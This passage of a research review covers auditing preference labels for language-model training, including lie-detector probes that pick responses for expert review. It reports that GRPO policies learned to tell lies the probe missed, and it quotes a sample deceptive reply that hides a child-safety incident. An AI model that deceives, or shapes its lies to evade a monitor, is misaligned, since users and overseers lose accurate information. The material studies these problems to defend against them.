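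Reversal repairs a comparison only if the other response is better. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 comparisons that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had not. Many of the flagged ones had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. The responses to these were often generic or made up, and some of the labels were correct. Removal takes such comparisons out of the data, while reversal keeps them and makes the correct labels wrong.

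Comparisons between two equally harmful responses cause a similar problem. GPT-4o tended to pick one roughly at random, so it left about half of these comparisons in the data. The six models often split on them, which made removal more likely.

#### How voting changes precision

A made-up example shows how much voting could help. Suppose 20% of all labels are wrong, and each of six models independently rejects 70% of the wrong labels and 20% of the correct ones. Flags from one model would have a precision of 47%, so reversing every flagged label would create more errors than it fixed. Flagging only the labels that at least four models reject would catch 74% of the wrong labels and flag only 1.7% of the correct ones, which raises precision to 92%. Requiring all six models to reject a label would catch just 12% of the wrong labels, with almost no false alarms.

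This may partly explain why reversal did relatively well with unanimous flags, beating removal on HH and HelpSteer2. But reversal still did worse than no cleaning on three of the four datasets, so many of the unanimous flags were probably not simple mistakes.

Real reward models also make many of the same errors. Yeh and Li chose their six from the top of RewardBench, a public leaderboard, and three of them are versions of Gemma 2 27B. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the leaderboard's top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data. Agreement among six such models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among six independent ones.

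#### How far to trust the results

PrefCleanBench has no ground truth for which labels are wrong, so it can't measure a detector's precision or true positive rate. It measures only the quality of the models trained on the cleaned data, as judged by other models. Using models as judges is a particular problem for the voting methods, because a policy trained on labels that reward models agree with should score well with another reward model whether or not people would prefer it. However, Yeh and Li found substantial agreement between people and GPT-4o on 50 HH prompts. Two further reward models also mostly ranked majority voting with removal first, although one of them scored the uncleaned UltraFeedback policy higher.

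Some of the gains may have little to do with wrong labels. Keeping the 6,000 prompts with the most tags discards more than 96% of HH without using the labels, yet the resulting policy had the highest win-tie rate on that dataset, at 76%. None of the 13 methods removes data at random, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from fixing errors and how much from having less data or better prompts.

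On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the comparisons that all six models rejected lowered the reward from 6.32 to 3.27, but removing every comparison that at least four rejected raised it to 8.48. This odd result may mean that training was unstable on this dataset. If so, small differences elsewhere in the table mean little.

Majority voting with removal also worked fairly well in other settings. It raised the average reward in 30 of 32 tests with eight training algorithms. Across five base models, it always helped on HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but lowered the reward in five of the ten tests on the other two datasets. It was also cheap. Voting on all of HH took less than six hours on four H200 GPUs, while scoring the same data with GPT-4o cost about $350.

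### When reversal worked

Liu and colleagues got better results from reversal. They collected 40 million comparisons and used human labels, language models and reward models to choose 26 million to keep. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. When they reversed comparisons from the 14 million they had rejected and added them to the training data, the average rose to 88.6. Reversal also helped at every earlier stage of their process.

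Their flags were probably more precise than most flags in PrefCleanBench, because in the earlier stages they reversed a label only if it had failed checks that drew on both human judgements and language models. Their result also concerns reward models, not policies, and some of the gain may come from the extra data.

Experiments on HH have produced conflicting results. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on the original labels and reversed the 25% that contradicted its scores. Reversing them raised the DPO policy's win rate against a version without preference training from 51.0% to 55.7%. In PrefCleanBench, reversing labels with low reward gaps made the HH policy worse. The two experiments used different base models and judges, so neither settles whether the reversed labels were mostly wrong.

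### Sending selected comparisons to people

Reviewing every comparison would be expensive, and reviewing a random sample is inefficient. In the example with 10,000 comparisons, reviewers with a 10% error rate who check 2,400 random labels would reduce the number of wrong labels by 240, or one for every ten reviews. If they check the 2,400 flagged labels instead, they would reduce it by 1,360, or one for every 1.8 reviews.

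Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues designed RLTHF around this idea. GPT-4o labels every comparison, and a reward model trained on those labels ranks the comparisons by reward gap. The method keeps labels with high gaps, reverses those with extremely negative gaps and sends the next most suspicious ones to a person. It then trains a new reward model on the human labels and the most trustworthy machine labels, and repeats the process.

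| | HH | TL;DR (summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons with human labels | 6% | 7% |
| Reward model accuracy, GPT-4o labels only | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Reward model accuracy after targeted review | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Policy win rate, GPT-4o labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Policy win rate, same number of random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Policy win rate, targeted review | 58.1% | 62.3% |
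| Policy win rate, human labels throughout | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On HH, 6% is just under 10,000 of the 161,000 labels. Besides choosing which comparisons to review, the full method counted each human label four times and left doubtful machine labels out of training. Without those two steps, five rounds of review raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8%, while the full method reached 87.7%.

In this experiment, the researchers used a reward model to reverse 20% to 25% of the datasets' labels, then used the resulting labels in place of human reviewers. The simulated reviewers therefore always gave the answer that counted as correct. Because a reward model had helped decide those answers, the errors were easier for another reward model to find, so a real audit would probably need more labels.

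A similar division of work has succeeded in robotics. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model to compare clips of simulated robots. The method kept the labels that fitted the reward model, reversed those that strongly contradicted it, and sent some of the uncertain ones to human labelers. With 1,000 human labels, it matched the success rate that a standard method reached with 2,000. Filtering without any human labels did not work.

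#### Tests with real reviewers

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing with people at Google DeepMind. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini was accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, while the majority verdict of several crowd workers was right 80.6%. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

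On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, the fact-checker's accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the crowd workers' was 71.3%. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Sentences averaged about 5.5 human ratings each, so this would take roughly 1,500 ratings, compared with more than 10,000 for the whole set.

The gain was much smaller in a later test on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% correctly, and sending selected questions to people raised this to 69.3%. On 8.9% of the questions, the model was wrong and people were right, so sending exactly those questions to people could have added up to 8.9 points. The model was about as confident in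 its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence did little to help find those questions.

That is a reason to look for a better signal than a model's stated confidence. Cundy and Gleave, for example, use a lie detector to choose which comparisons get expert labels. But a better way to choose comparisons can't help if the reviewers don't know the answer either.

### What reviewers need to know

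The 10% error rate in the example assumes that reviewers judge each flagged comparison afresh and do it well. Suppose instead that they work from the same information as the original raters, repeating 70% of the original mistakes and wrongly changing 10% of the correct flagged labels. Of the 1,600 wrong labels they receive, 1,120 stay wrong, and they add 80 new errors. Adding the 400 errors the detector missed brings the total to 1,600 of the 10,000 labels, or 16%. Reversing every flagged label would require no reviewers and leave 12% wrong.

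A second reviewer who doesn't know about boiling points at altitude may well choose "100 °C" for the same reason the first rater did. Looking it up would solve the problem. Liu and colleagues measured how much such help is worth by having the same annotators check three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions:

| What annotators could use | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new human checks | 71.0 |
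| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, plus notes on the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants that could run code | 74.2 |

The gain from a second look alone is too small to mean much, since reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. The 3.2-point gain with the full protocol is more convincing. The protocol required annotators to search the web for factual claims and test any code, but left the final decision to them. These checks take time, so each label probably cost more.

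Reconsidering a hasty judgement can help even without new information. In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to give an immediate verdict, then reconsider unless one choice was at least about 148 times as probable as the other. This raised its average accuracy on three benchmarks from 76.8% to 81.1%, while reconsidering every comparison gave 82.9%. A developer could use a similar step to clear some flags before paying a person to review the rest. It wouldn't help with mistakes the model is confident about.

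Even a large number of cheap comparisons can't fully replace trusted labels. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a fixed budget between true answers and cheaper human judgements about which of two AI answers is closer to the truth. They prove that without some true answers, an estimate can stay wrong however much data there is. This holds even though their model assumes that people always pick the closer answer. Whether comparisons are worth buying as well depends on how much information they add for their price.

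### Whether reviewers defer to the flag

A reviewer who sees that a detector has flagged a label may simply follow the flag. If all reviewers did so, every flagged label would be reversed, and 12% of the labels in the example would be wrong. If they followed the flag half the time and otherwise judged independently with a 10% error rate, 9.2% would be wrong, compared with 6.4% if they always judged independently. Badly informed reviewers would do better by following the flag, since their own judgement leaves 16% wrong, but the developer could get the same result without paying them by reversing every flagged label.

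Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of help from the AI fact-checker and found that what reviewers see makes a large difference. Showing its explanation, confidence and verdict led people to rely on it too much, but showing only the search results and quotations it had found did not. Having people judge the low-confidence sentences with this evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. As the raters gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading forms of help made their judgements worse.

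Xu, Dahmani and colleagues saw the same tendency when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with an explanation of each. On questions where the model had low confidence, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's 37.7%. Accuracy improved by 17.4 points where the model was right but only by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. In a label audit, people who behave like this would accept most correct flags but miss many false alarms.

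A language model's suggestions can sway raters even on matters of taste. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found this effect among crowd workers on a deliberately ambiguous labelling task, though it notes that experts might be more willing to disagree with the model.

Some people also resist suggestions more than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked tables of emissions data that an AI had already filled in. Those with a more negative view of AI changed more entries, including some correct ones, but were more accurate overall because they let fewer errors through. The quality of the AI's work on the first three tables did not affect how people checked the next seven, so a few obvious mistakes at the start may not make reviewers more careful.

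In all these studies, people saw an AI's answer or evidence, not a warning that an earlier rater was probably wrong, so we don't know how large the effect would be in a label audit. Developers can avoid most of the problem by hiding the flag and the original label from the reviewer, shuffling the two responses, and providing sources instead of a verdict.

Reviewers might still guess that most of the labels in their queue are wrong, so it helps to mix in some comparisons that the detector didn't flag. These also show how much the detector misses. If accurate reviewers checked 400 random unflagged comparisons in the example, they would find about 21 wrong labels, and the developer could then estimate that the detector had missed about 400 wrong labels in all.

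## A test of the whole scheme: lie detectors that choose which labels experts review

Cundy and Gleave, of the research organisation FAR.AI, used a probe to choose which comparisons experts would review, then trained policies on the resulting labels. Their experiment comes closest to testing the whole process, from a model's activations to a finished policy.

The method is called Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors, or SOLiD. A probe scores every response for signs of deception. Experts judge the responses it flags, cheaper raters judge the rest, and the labels are used to train a policy in the usual way.

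SOLiD uses its probe to look for lies rather than wrong labels, so it is not quite a label audit. The probe runs before anyone has labelled the responses, and a lie only produces a wrong label if the rater prefers it. If a cheap rater would have rejected the lie anyway, sending it to an expert doesn't improve the label.

### The dataset and the probe

Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 invented conversations written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each conversation starts with notes for an AI assistant, at least one of which contains an awkward fact. A user then asks a question that touches on that fact. Of the two responses, one reveals it and the other hides it by leaving it out, playing it down, exaggerating or making something up.

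In one example, an entertainment app recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter. The chief financial officer has heard rumours and asks the assistant if anything unusual has happened. The truthful response describes the incident, while the deceptive one says there was none and reports that usage is up 12%.

The researchers used 5% of the examples to build the probe, 5% to test the finished policies and the remaining 58,500 for preference training. Their linear probe reads the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of a response. Given a random lie and a random truthful response, it scored the lie as more suspicious 99.3% of the time. At a threshold that caught about 91% of the lies, it flagged about 1% of the truthful responses. Catching more than 99% of the lies meant flagging over 10% of the truthful responses.

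The probe seems to respond to more than style. Cundy and Gleave rewrote one lie as casual speech, as verse and in Russian, and the probe still gave each version a probability of deception above 99.9%. It gave a probability near zero to a truthful sentence that differed from the lie by only a few words. However, they also wrote a lie that scored only 7%, so a policy could in principle learn to do the same.

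### From lies to labels

No people labelled the 58,500 comparisons. Cundy and Gleave simulated the raters by giving each response a fixed score:

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Lie that the probe did not flag | 2 |
| Truthful response | 1 |
| Lie that the probe flagged | −1 |

The first score represents a cheap rater who falls for the lie, and the last represents an expert who recognises it. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the gaps between scores into labels. An unflagged lie leads the truth by one point, so it wins sigmoid(1) = 73% of the time. A flagged lie trails by two points and wins sigmoid(−2) = 12% of the time. (The 2025 paper prints 5% for the second figure, but the scores give 12%, which is also the figure in a 2026 follow-up.)

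If the probe's true positive rate is t, the share of labels that favour the lie is:

share = 0.73 × (1 − t) + 0.12 × t

| True positive rate | Unflagged lies in 58,500 comparisons | Labels that favour the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58,500 | 73% |
| 60% | 23,400 | 36% |
| 70% | 17,550 | 30% |
| 80% | 11,700 | 24% |
| 90% | 5,850 | 18% |
| 99% | 585 | 13% |

Every comparison contains a lie, so a perfect lie detector would flag all of them. The cheap raters would have mislabeled 73% of these comparisons, so the detector's precision at finding wrong labels would be 73%.

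A policy's incentive to lie depends on the probe's true positive rate, t. A lie scores 2 if the probe misses it and −1 if the probe catches it, so its average score is 2 − 3t. This is below the truth's score of 1 whenever t is above one third, and all the detectors in the main experiments were well above that. A policy that lied without regard to the probe would therefore do worse than an honest one. Lying could score better than honesty only if the policy learned to tell the kinds of lie that the probe misses.

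### When the policies lied

Cundy and Gleave first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the chosen responses, then trained this reference model further, using DPO for some policies and GRPO with a reward model for others. They did not use the probe after the labelling.

GPT-4o judged whether the finished policies' responses to test prompts were deceptive. It agreed with the researchers on 91 of 100 responses. By this measure, the original Llama model already lied in about 22% of its responses, so a low rate of deception after training may mean that training removed some lies rather than introduced a few.

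Three of the trained policies give an idea of the range, based on 100 responses from each:

| Training method | Probe's true positive rate | Deceptive responses |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, a sensitive probe led to mostly honest policies, while a less sensitive one led to policies that lied in more than 85% of their responses. The change was abrupt, but different parts of the paper give different thresholds for it, between true positive rates of about 60% and 75%.

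At a true positive rate of 70%, seven in ten labels favour the truthful response, but GRPO could still produce a policy that nearly always lied. Random errors at a similar rate did much less damage to Shen and colleagues' reward models. Most of the errors here are systematic because they fall on the lies that the probe misses, and a reward model can learn to recognise those lies.

DPO was much less sensitive to the probe's accuracy. Deception rose gradually as the true positive rate fell, but stayed under 25% at realistic rates. In the table above, about 23% of the labels behind the DPO policy would favour the lie, and the policy lied in 15% of its responses. It had learned some of the labels' general tendency to favour lies, but apparently not how to tailor a lie to the probe, which is harder to learn from one fixed pair of responses per prompt.

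#### The effect of the KL penalty

The KL penalty, which keeps a policy close to its reference model, strongly affected GRPO when the probe was only moderately sensitive. With a true positive rate of about 68% and a penalty strength β below 0.05, about 90% of the responses were lies that the probe didn't flag. Raising β reduced deception towards zero. With a true positive rate of about 91%, the penalty mattered much less because there was less to gain from lying. Changing β didn't significantly affect DPO. In tests with a true positive rate of about 90%, DPO kept deception below 10% even with very weak penalties.

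The penalty also kept the text varied, since the policies with the weakest penalties produced nearly identical, formulaic responses. But the penalty can only preserve honesty that the reference model already has. In this experiment, the reference model rarely lied, even when many of the chosen responses it had imitated were lies.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a true positive rate above 90%, a strong penalty and, where possible, a method that learns from fixed responses, such as DPO. Such methods usually perform slightly worse, however.

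### How a missed lie reaches the policy

In the GRPO runs, the probe affects the policy only through the reward model. Suppose the reward model can detect lies but can't predict which ones the probe would flag. At a true positive rate of 70%, lies win about 30% of comparisons in the reward model's training data, so it learns to score every lie about 0.8 points below the truth. The policy trained on those scores should be honest.

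Now suppose the reward model can distinguish flagged lies from unflagged ones. It learns to score flagged lies two points below the truth and unflagged lies one point above it. Once GRPO samples an unflagged lie, training makes similar lies more likely.

Which of these happens depends partly on how many examples the reward model gets. It has 17,550 unflagged lies to learn from at a true positive rate of 70%, but only 585 at 99%. Cundy and Gleave measured the effect with a variant of the reward model that learned directly from the true scores instead of from the labels:

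| Probe's true positive rate | Unflagged lies that the reward model scored correctly |
|---|---|
| About 60% | About 70% |
| 70% | About 55% |
| 88% | About 35% |
| Near 100% | Almost none |

This supports the explanation but may not be all of it. As the true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the reward model got better at recognising unflagged lies by a factor of about 1.6, while the policy's rate of deception rose from about 25% to about 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's improvement alone could cause such a large rise in deception. GRPO may magnify small differences, because it keeps pushing the policy towards whatever scores highest, even when the margin is small.

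The variant reward model also needed a better probe. Policies trained with it became mostly honest only when the probe's true positive rate was above about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. Because the variant learns more from the same number of examples, Cundy and Gleave treat it as a stand-in for a stronger reward model. If that is right, future reward models may need better probes than today's models do.

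### Results with larger models

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, including Cundy and Gleave, tested whether this happens as models grow. They ran SOLiD on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They used a relative of GRPO, didn't test DPO, and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every policy moved about the same distance from its reference model.

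Their main measure is undetected deception, the share of all responses that are lies the probe fails to flag at a fixed threshold. With a true positive rate of 99% during labelling, undetected deception was 34% for the smallest Llama model and 14% for the largest. This decline with model size was statistically significant for Llama at true positive rates of 80% and above, even without the 405-billion-parameter model, which the researchers trained only once per setting because of limited resources. Qwen models showed a similar trend at 90% and 99%, but no significant one at 70% or below.

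This is better than many people would have expected, since a larger policy might have been better at finding lies that the probe misses. But it doesn't show that the review scheme works better on larger models, because they already lied less before any of this training. On the same kind of test prompts, the smallest models had lied in around 80% of their responses, and the largest in fewer than 20%. Some of the small models' lies were probably things they made up because they couldn't follow the notes.

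Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to separate the two influences. For each reward model, they measured how often it scored an unflagged lie above a truthful response. This preference for lies was weaker when the probe had been more sensitive. Policies lied more when the preference was stronger, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.87 for different groups of Llama runs and 0.73 to 0.94 for Qwen. The reference model's own rate of undetected deception also helped predict the final policy's rate. In 12 of 14 sets of experiments, the two effects did not differ significantly in size.

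At true positive rates of 80% and below, larger reward models preferred unflagged lies more strongly, as Cundy and Gleave had feared. Undetected deception could still fall because the larger reference models were already more honest. A large model that started out deceptive might not show the same improvement. These are correlations across training runs, so some other effect of size could explain both.

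The 14% figure also comes from a setting where experts judge 99% of the lies. That much review should produce honest labels, and the 14% may come mostly from the reference model and from the 12% of labels that favour a lie even after expert review.

#### A stricter judge

The two papers' rates of deception are not directly comparable, because Hollinsworth and colleagues gave GPT-4o stricter instructions, which count misleading omissions as deception. They tested both sets of instructions on the same 200 responses from an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with a true positive rate of 70%. GPT-4o classed 57.5% of the responses as deceptive under the old instructions and 74% under the new ones. A person read the 33 responses that received different verdicts, without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the one from the new instructions on 28.

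The first paper therefore probably understates how often its policies misled people, possibly for the DPO policies as well as the GRPO ones. The overall pattern holds when the judge changes, although deception rose more gradually in the second study as the probe became less sensitive.

### Saving on experts

SOLiD saves no expert time in DolusChat, where half of all responses are lies, even though a developer would use it to save that time. Cundy and Gleave give an example with 120,000 responses, a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. Experts would have to make 6,000 judgements to train the probe and 48,600 more on flagged responses.

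Random spot checks could remove the incentive to lie with fewer expert reviews. If experts check a random share s of the responses and give every lie they find a score of −1, a lie scores 2 − 3s on average. This falls below the truth's score of 1 once experts check more than 40,000 responses, a third of the total.

The probe has an advantage when lies are rarer. Suppose 10% of the responses are lies, and the developer trains a probe with fewer examples, using 300 lies. Cundy and Gleave found that this was enough for a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. Experts would judge 3,000 responses to find the 300 lies, then another 15,000 that the probe flags. The total of 18,000 is less than half of what random checks would need. This estimate assumes that the policy doesn't learn to lie in ways the probe misses.

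#### Rejecting flagged responses without review

SOLiD-Defer is a variant that skips expert review and gives every flagged response a score of −1, even if the response is true. In the first example, this saves all 48,600 judgements on flagged responses, and experts are needed only to train the probe.

False alarms now damage the labels instead of just wasting expert time. A flagged truthful response scores three points lower than an unflagged lie, so the label favors the lie 95% of the time. If the probe flags both responses, the label is random.

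In Cundy and Gleave's first trials, SOLiD-Defer gave mostly honest policies at true positive rates of 80% to 90%. Deception rose again above that, and one policy at 95% was much more deceptive than the others. They suspected that the false alarms had given the reward model extra information about the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see this problem. In their tests, undetected deception was roughly 10% to 20% at true positive rates of 90% and above, about the same as with expert review. The results were noisier with less sensitive probes.

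The variant even held up when a probe trained on other data flagged about half of all truthful responses, in a test with an 8-billion-parameter model and a true positive rate of 99%. If the flags on the two responses in a pair are independent, about 31% of the labels would favour the lie:

| Flagged by the probe | Share of comparisons | Lie wins |
|---|---|---|
| Only the lie | 49.5% | 12% |
| Both responses | 49.5% | 50% |
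| Only the truthful response | 0.5% | 95% |
| Neither | 0.5% | 73% |

That is almost the same error rate as in ordinary SOLiD with a true positive rate of 70%, where a policy of the same size lied in most of its responses. The results probably differ because most of the errors here are random and don't favour any particular kind of lie, while most of those in ordinary SOLiD favour the lies that the probe misses. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that plainly honest responses still earn more reward on average than doubtful ones, but they didn't test it.

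So the errors a probe misses can matter more to an auditor than the errors it creates, even when it creates many more. This would not hold if the false alarms had a pattern of their own. For example, if the probe tended to flag truthful responses that admit uncertainty, SOLiD-Defer would train the policy to sound certain.

### When the probe meets new data

So far, the probe has mostly been tested on responses like those it was trained on. But a developer may have no labelled lies from the data it wants to audit. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore trained probes on two other datasets and applied them to DolusChat. One was MASK, in which instructions pressure a model to lie. The other, TrueFalseFacts, contains 612 simple statements, such as the false claim that the daisy is the world's largest flower.

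Undetected deception stayed close to the level with a DolusChat probe, but false alarms rose sharply. Hollinsworth and colleagues give the false positive rates at a true positive rate of 90% in their summary of the work. The last two columns show what those rates would mean for 10,000 responses of which 1,000 are lies:

| Model | Probe's training data | False positive rate | Flagged responses | Precision |
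|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | DolusChat | 0.3% | 927 | 97% |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% | 1,233 | 73% |
| Llama | TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 2,160 | 42% |
| Qwen | DolusChat | 1.9% | 1,071 | 84% |
| Qwen | MASK, best case | 43% | 4,770 | 19% |
| Qwen | MASK, worst case | 67% | 6,930 | 13% |

In the worst case, the developer would pay experts to read more than two thirds of the data and might as well have them read all of it. These precisions are also for finding lies, and the precision for finding wrong labels would be lower because raters reject some lies without help.

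Changing which model wrote the responses can have the same effect as changing their subject. The lies in DolusChat come from other companies' models. When the researchers had the Llama models write their own responses to the same prompts, the original probe flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's truthful responses at high true positive rates. Training the probe on the model's own responses largely solved this. An auditor whose preference data contains responses from many models, as OLMo's does, would probably need examples of lies from all of them.

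#### Lies that nobody asked for

To collect lies written by the Llama models themselves, the researchers usually had to instruct the models to deceive. The models told a minority of the lies without that instruction, and at its working threshold the probe flagged only 9% of these for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much. The researchers compared each uninstructed lie with a truthful response to the same prompt. Probes trained on the models' own responses gave the lie a higher suspicion score 61% of the time for the smaller model and 72% for the larger one. Probes trained on the original DolusChat responses did little better than chance, at 54% and 53%. For instructed lies, the figures were between 90% and 100%.

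Hollinsworth and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the uninstructed lies are subtle. In some, the assistant reveals the awkward fact almost as plainly as in the truthful version. A small language model decided which responses counted as lies, so a few may not be lies. There were also only 271 uninstructed lies for the smaller model and 122 for the larger.

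Still, these lies are the most similar to the falsehoods in ordinary preference data, where nobody tells the models to deceive. If a probe flags few of them, the high true positive rates in the main experiments are weak evidence of how many it would catch in a real audit. According to the same experiments, a probe with a low true positive rate can leave an on-policy learner with a strong incentive to lie.

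### How real preference data would differ

In the simulation, every unflagged lie has the same 73% chance of being chosen, however clumsy it is, and the expert always knows the truth. Real raters would notice the clumsier lies and fall for the others, so their errors would depend on how persuasive a lie is as well as on whether the probe missed it. They would probably also choose lies less often overall. The simulated cheap raters do worse than a coin toss, which makes the simulation a harsher test than most preference data would provide.

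DolusChat also has no measure of how useful a response is. Cundy and Gleave point out that this removes the main reason for employing cheap raters, which is that they can still tell a good honest answer from a poor one. So it's unclear whether a policy trained this way would become less helpful, for example by giving vague answers with nothing for a probe to flag. Hollinsworth and colleagues checked for odd or repetitive text and found only mild problems in the Llama models, but they didn't measure how the training affected the models' other abilities.

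In both studies, every comparison pairs a truthful response with a lie. Many real comparisons are between two true answers or two false ones, where a lie detector gives little help in choosing. Real raters also compare the two responses directly, whereas SOLiD sends each response separately to a cheap rater or an expert and then combines the scores.

The lies in DolusChat all conflict with notes in the prompt, so a language model can find them by reading the conversation, as GPT-4o did when it judged the results. Hollinsworth and colleagues concede that such a judge would outperform the probe here. Neither study compared the two as ways of choosing which responses experts review. The experiments show what happens to a policy when a detector of a given accuracy selects responses for review, but they don't show that the detector has to read activations.

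The training conditions may differ too. Neither study used reasoning models, whose long chains of thought could make lies harder to find, or easier if developers monitor the reasoning. Cundy and Gleave also worry that developers now train reasoning models with very weak KL penalties, which would remove one of the protections. Hollinsworth and colleagues let their policies move further from the reference model than Olmo 3 did in its final training run (a KL divergence of 0.15 compared with 0.075), so their setting was not unusually strict. But they accept that some developers let their models move further still.

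Finally, many rater errors involve factual mistakes. Nothing in the Everest prompt contradicts the "100 °C" answer, and the model that wrote it may have had the fact wrong. A probe trained on DolusChat might flag the answer if it detects falsehood in general, or miss it if it detects only conflicts with the prompt. Some evidence suggests that the two overlap in Llama models. The probe trained on simple true and false statements caught 90% of the lies in DolusChat, with a 14% false positive rate, when given an added exchange in which the assistant confirms that it answered truthfully. Neither study tested whether a probe trained on DolusChat can find factual mistakes.

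## Whether auditing captures most of the benefit of internal rewards

The lie-detector experiments used the probe only to choose which responses to send to an expert. A developer could instead have used the same probe's scores as the reward, without raters. Nobody appears to have trained the same model both ways, so the size of the difference must be estimated from other experiments.

### Measuring the benefit that an audit keeps

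A direct comparison would need three policies: one trained on the raw labels, one on the audited labels and one on the internal reward. With the same starting model, probe and test for all three, the benefit kept is:

recovered share = (score with audited labels − score with raw labels) / (score with internal reward − score with raw labels)

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a ratio of the same form, which they called the performance gap recovered. In these invented cases, the score is the percentage of factual questions a policy answers correctly:

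| Invented case | Raw labels | Audited labels | Internal reward | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods help | 60.0 | 69.0 | 72.0 | 75% |
| Almost nothing to gain | 60.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 | 75% |
| Both methods do harm | 60.0 | 57.0 | 56.0 | 75% |

Only the first row favors auditing. In the second row, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The formula would also divide by zero if the internal reward brought no gain. Anyone who quotes the share should therefore also quote the three scores.

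Using the probe to grade the policies would give an unfair advantage to the one trained on its scores. Each quality also needs its own measurement, because a policy can become more accurate while becoming less tactful.

### Four ways an internal reward can help

The simplest benefit of internal rewards is correctly ranking the two responses in each existing pair. An audit provides all of this benefit if the developer handles the flags well, because the same probe scores the same two responses.

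A probe can also score responses that no rater saw. During training, the policy might write that water boils at 85 °C on the summit of Everest, or that it can't boil there at all, and the probe can score both. If the probe is used only to audit labels, the reward model has to score these responses instead, and it may have learned the wrong rule from the corrected labels, such as that good answers mention air pressure.

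A reward model's accuracy on new responses depends partly on what its training data covers. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback. The models were accurate only where the training comparisons covered the relevant part of the test data and the gaps between the learned scores were large. Reversing labels does not improve coverage, and removing comparisons reduces it.

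The third benefit, which an audit of whole responses loses, is scoring individual claims. Suppose two answers each contain 60 claims, of which 14 are false in one and 16 in the other. A correct label favours the first answer, but it doesn't show which claims were false, and it rewards the 14 false ones along with the rest. A probe can score each claim separately. *Drop the Act* (2026) similarly uses a probe to score each reasoning step for whether the model wrote it only for show.

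The last is how much better one response is than another. Raw labels contain some information about this, since a response that wins 90% of similar comparisons gets a larger lead than one that wins 60%. An audit can destroy that information, because if a developer reverses every label that favours a falsehood, the truth wins 100% of the time whether the falsehood is a slightly wrong date or a dangerous dose. Giving labels different weights would preserve some of it.

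Probe scores aren't an ideal measure of size either. A probe for falsehood estimates how likely a claim is to be false, not how much the mistake matters. Its scores must also differ among the responses the policy currently writes. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which used a probe's score to train a model that writes tasks, found that a probe could be accurate on test examples and still give nearly every new task the same reward, leaving the model almost nothing to learn from.

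### A policy trained on probe scores

Goodfire's experiment on false claims is the most detailed case for using a probe as the reward. Prasad and colleagues used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long answers on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the checkable claims in roughly 77,000 of Gemma's answers and looked up each claim on the web twice. Of almost 5 million claims, it found 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and left the rest undecided.

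The researchers trained four probes on Gemma's activations:

- The first marks which words form a claim.
- The second estimates whether the claim is false.
- The third estimates whether a retraction withdraws the right part of a false claim.
- The fourth estimates whether a correction replaces it with something true.

The first two probes act as a monitor. When they flag a claim, the policy has to maintain, retract or correct it in a separate exchange. During training, the policy made 32 attempts at this for each flagged claim, the third or fourth probe scored them, and the update favoured the higher-scoring attempts.

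These probes measure only whether an attempt deals with the false claim, so the researchers also used the original Gemma to check that each attempt was readable and specific. Retracting is easier than correcting, so they capped the reward for retractions at 0.65 and adjusted it during training to keep corrections at about 60%.

#### Where the 58% came from

The untrained model made about 17.5 false claims per answer, and the full system reduced this by 58%. Of that reduction, 10 percentage points came from the policy making fewer false claims and 13 from its corrections and retractions. The remaining 35 came from inserting those corrections and retractions into the answer as the policy wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful.

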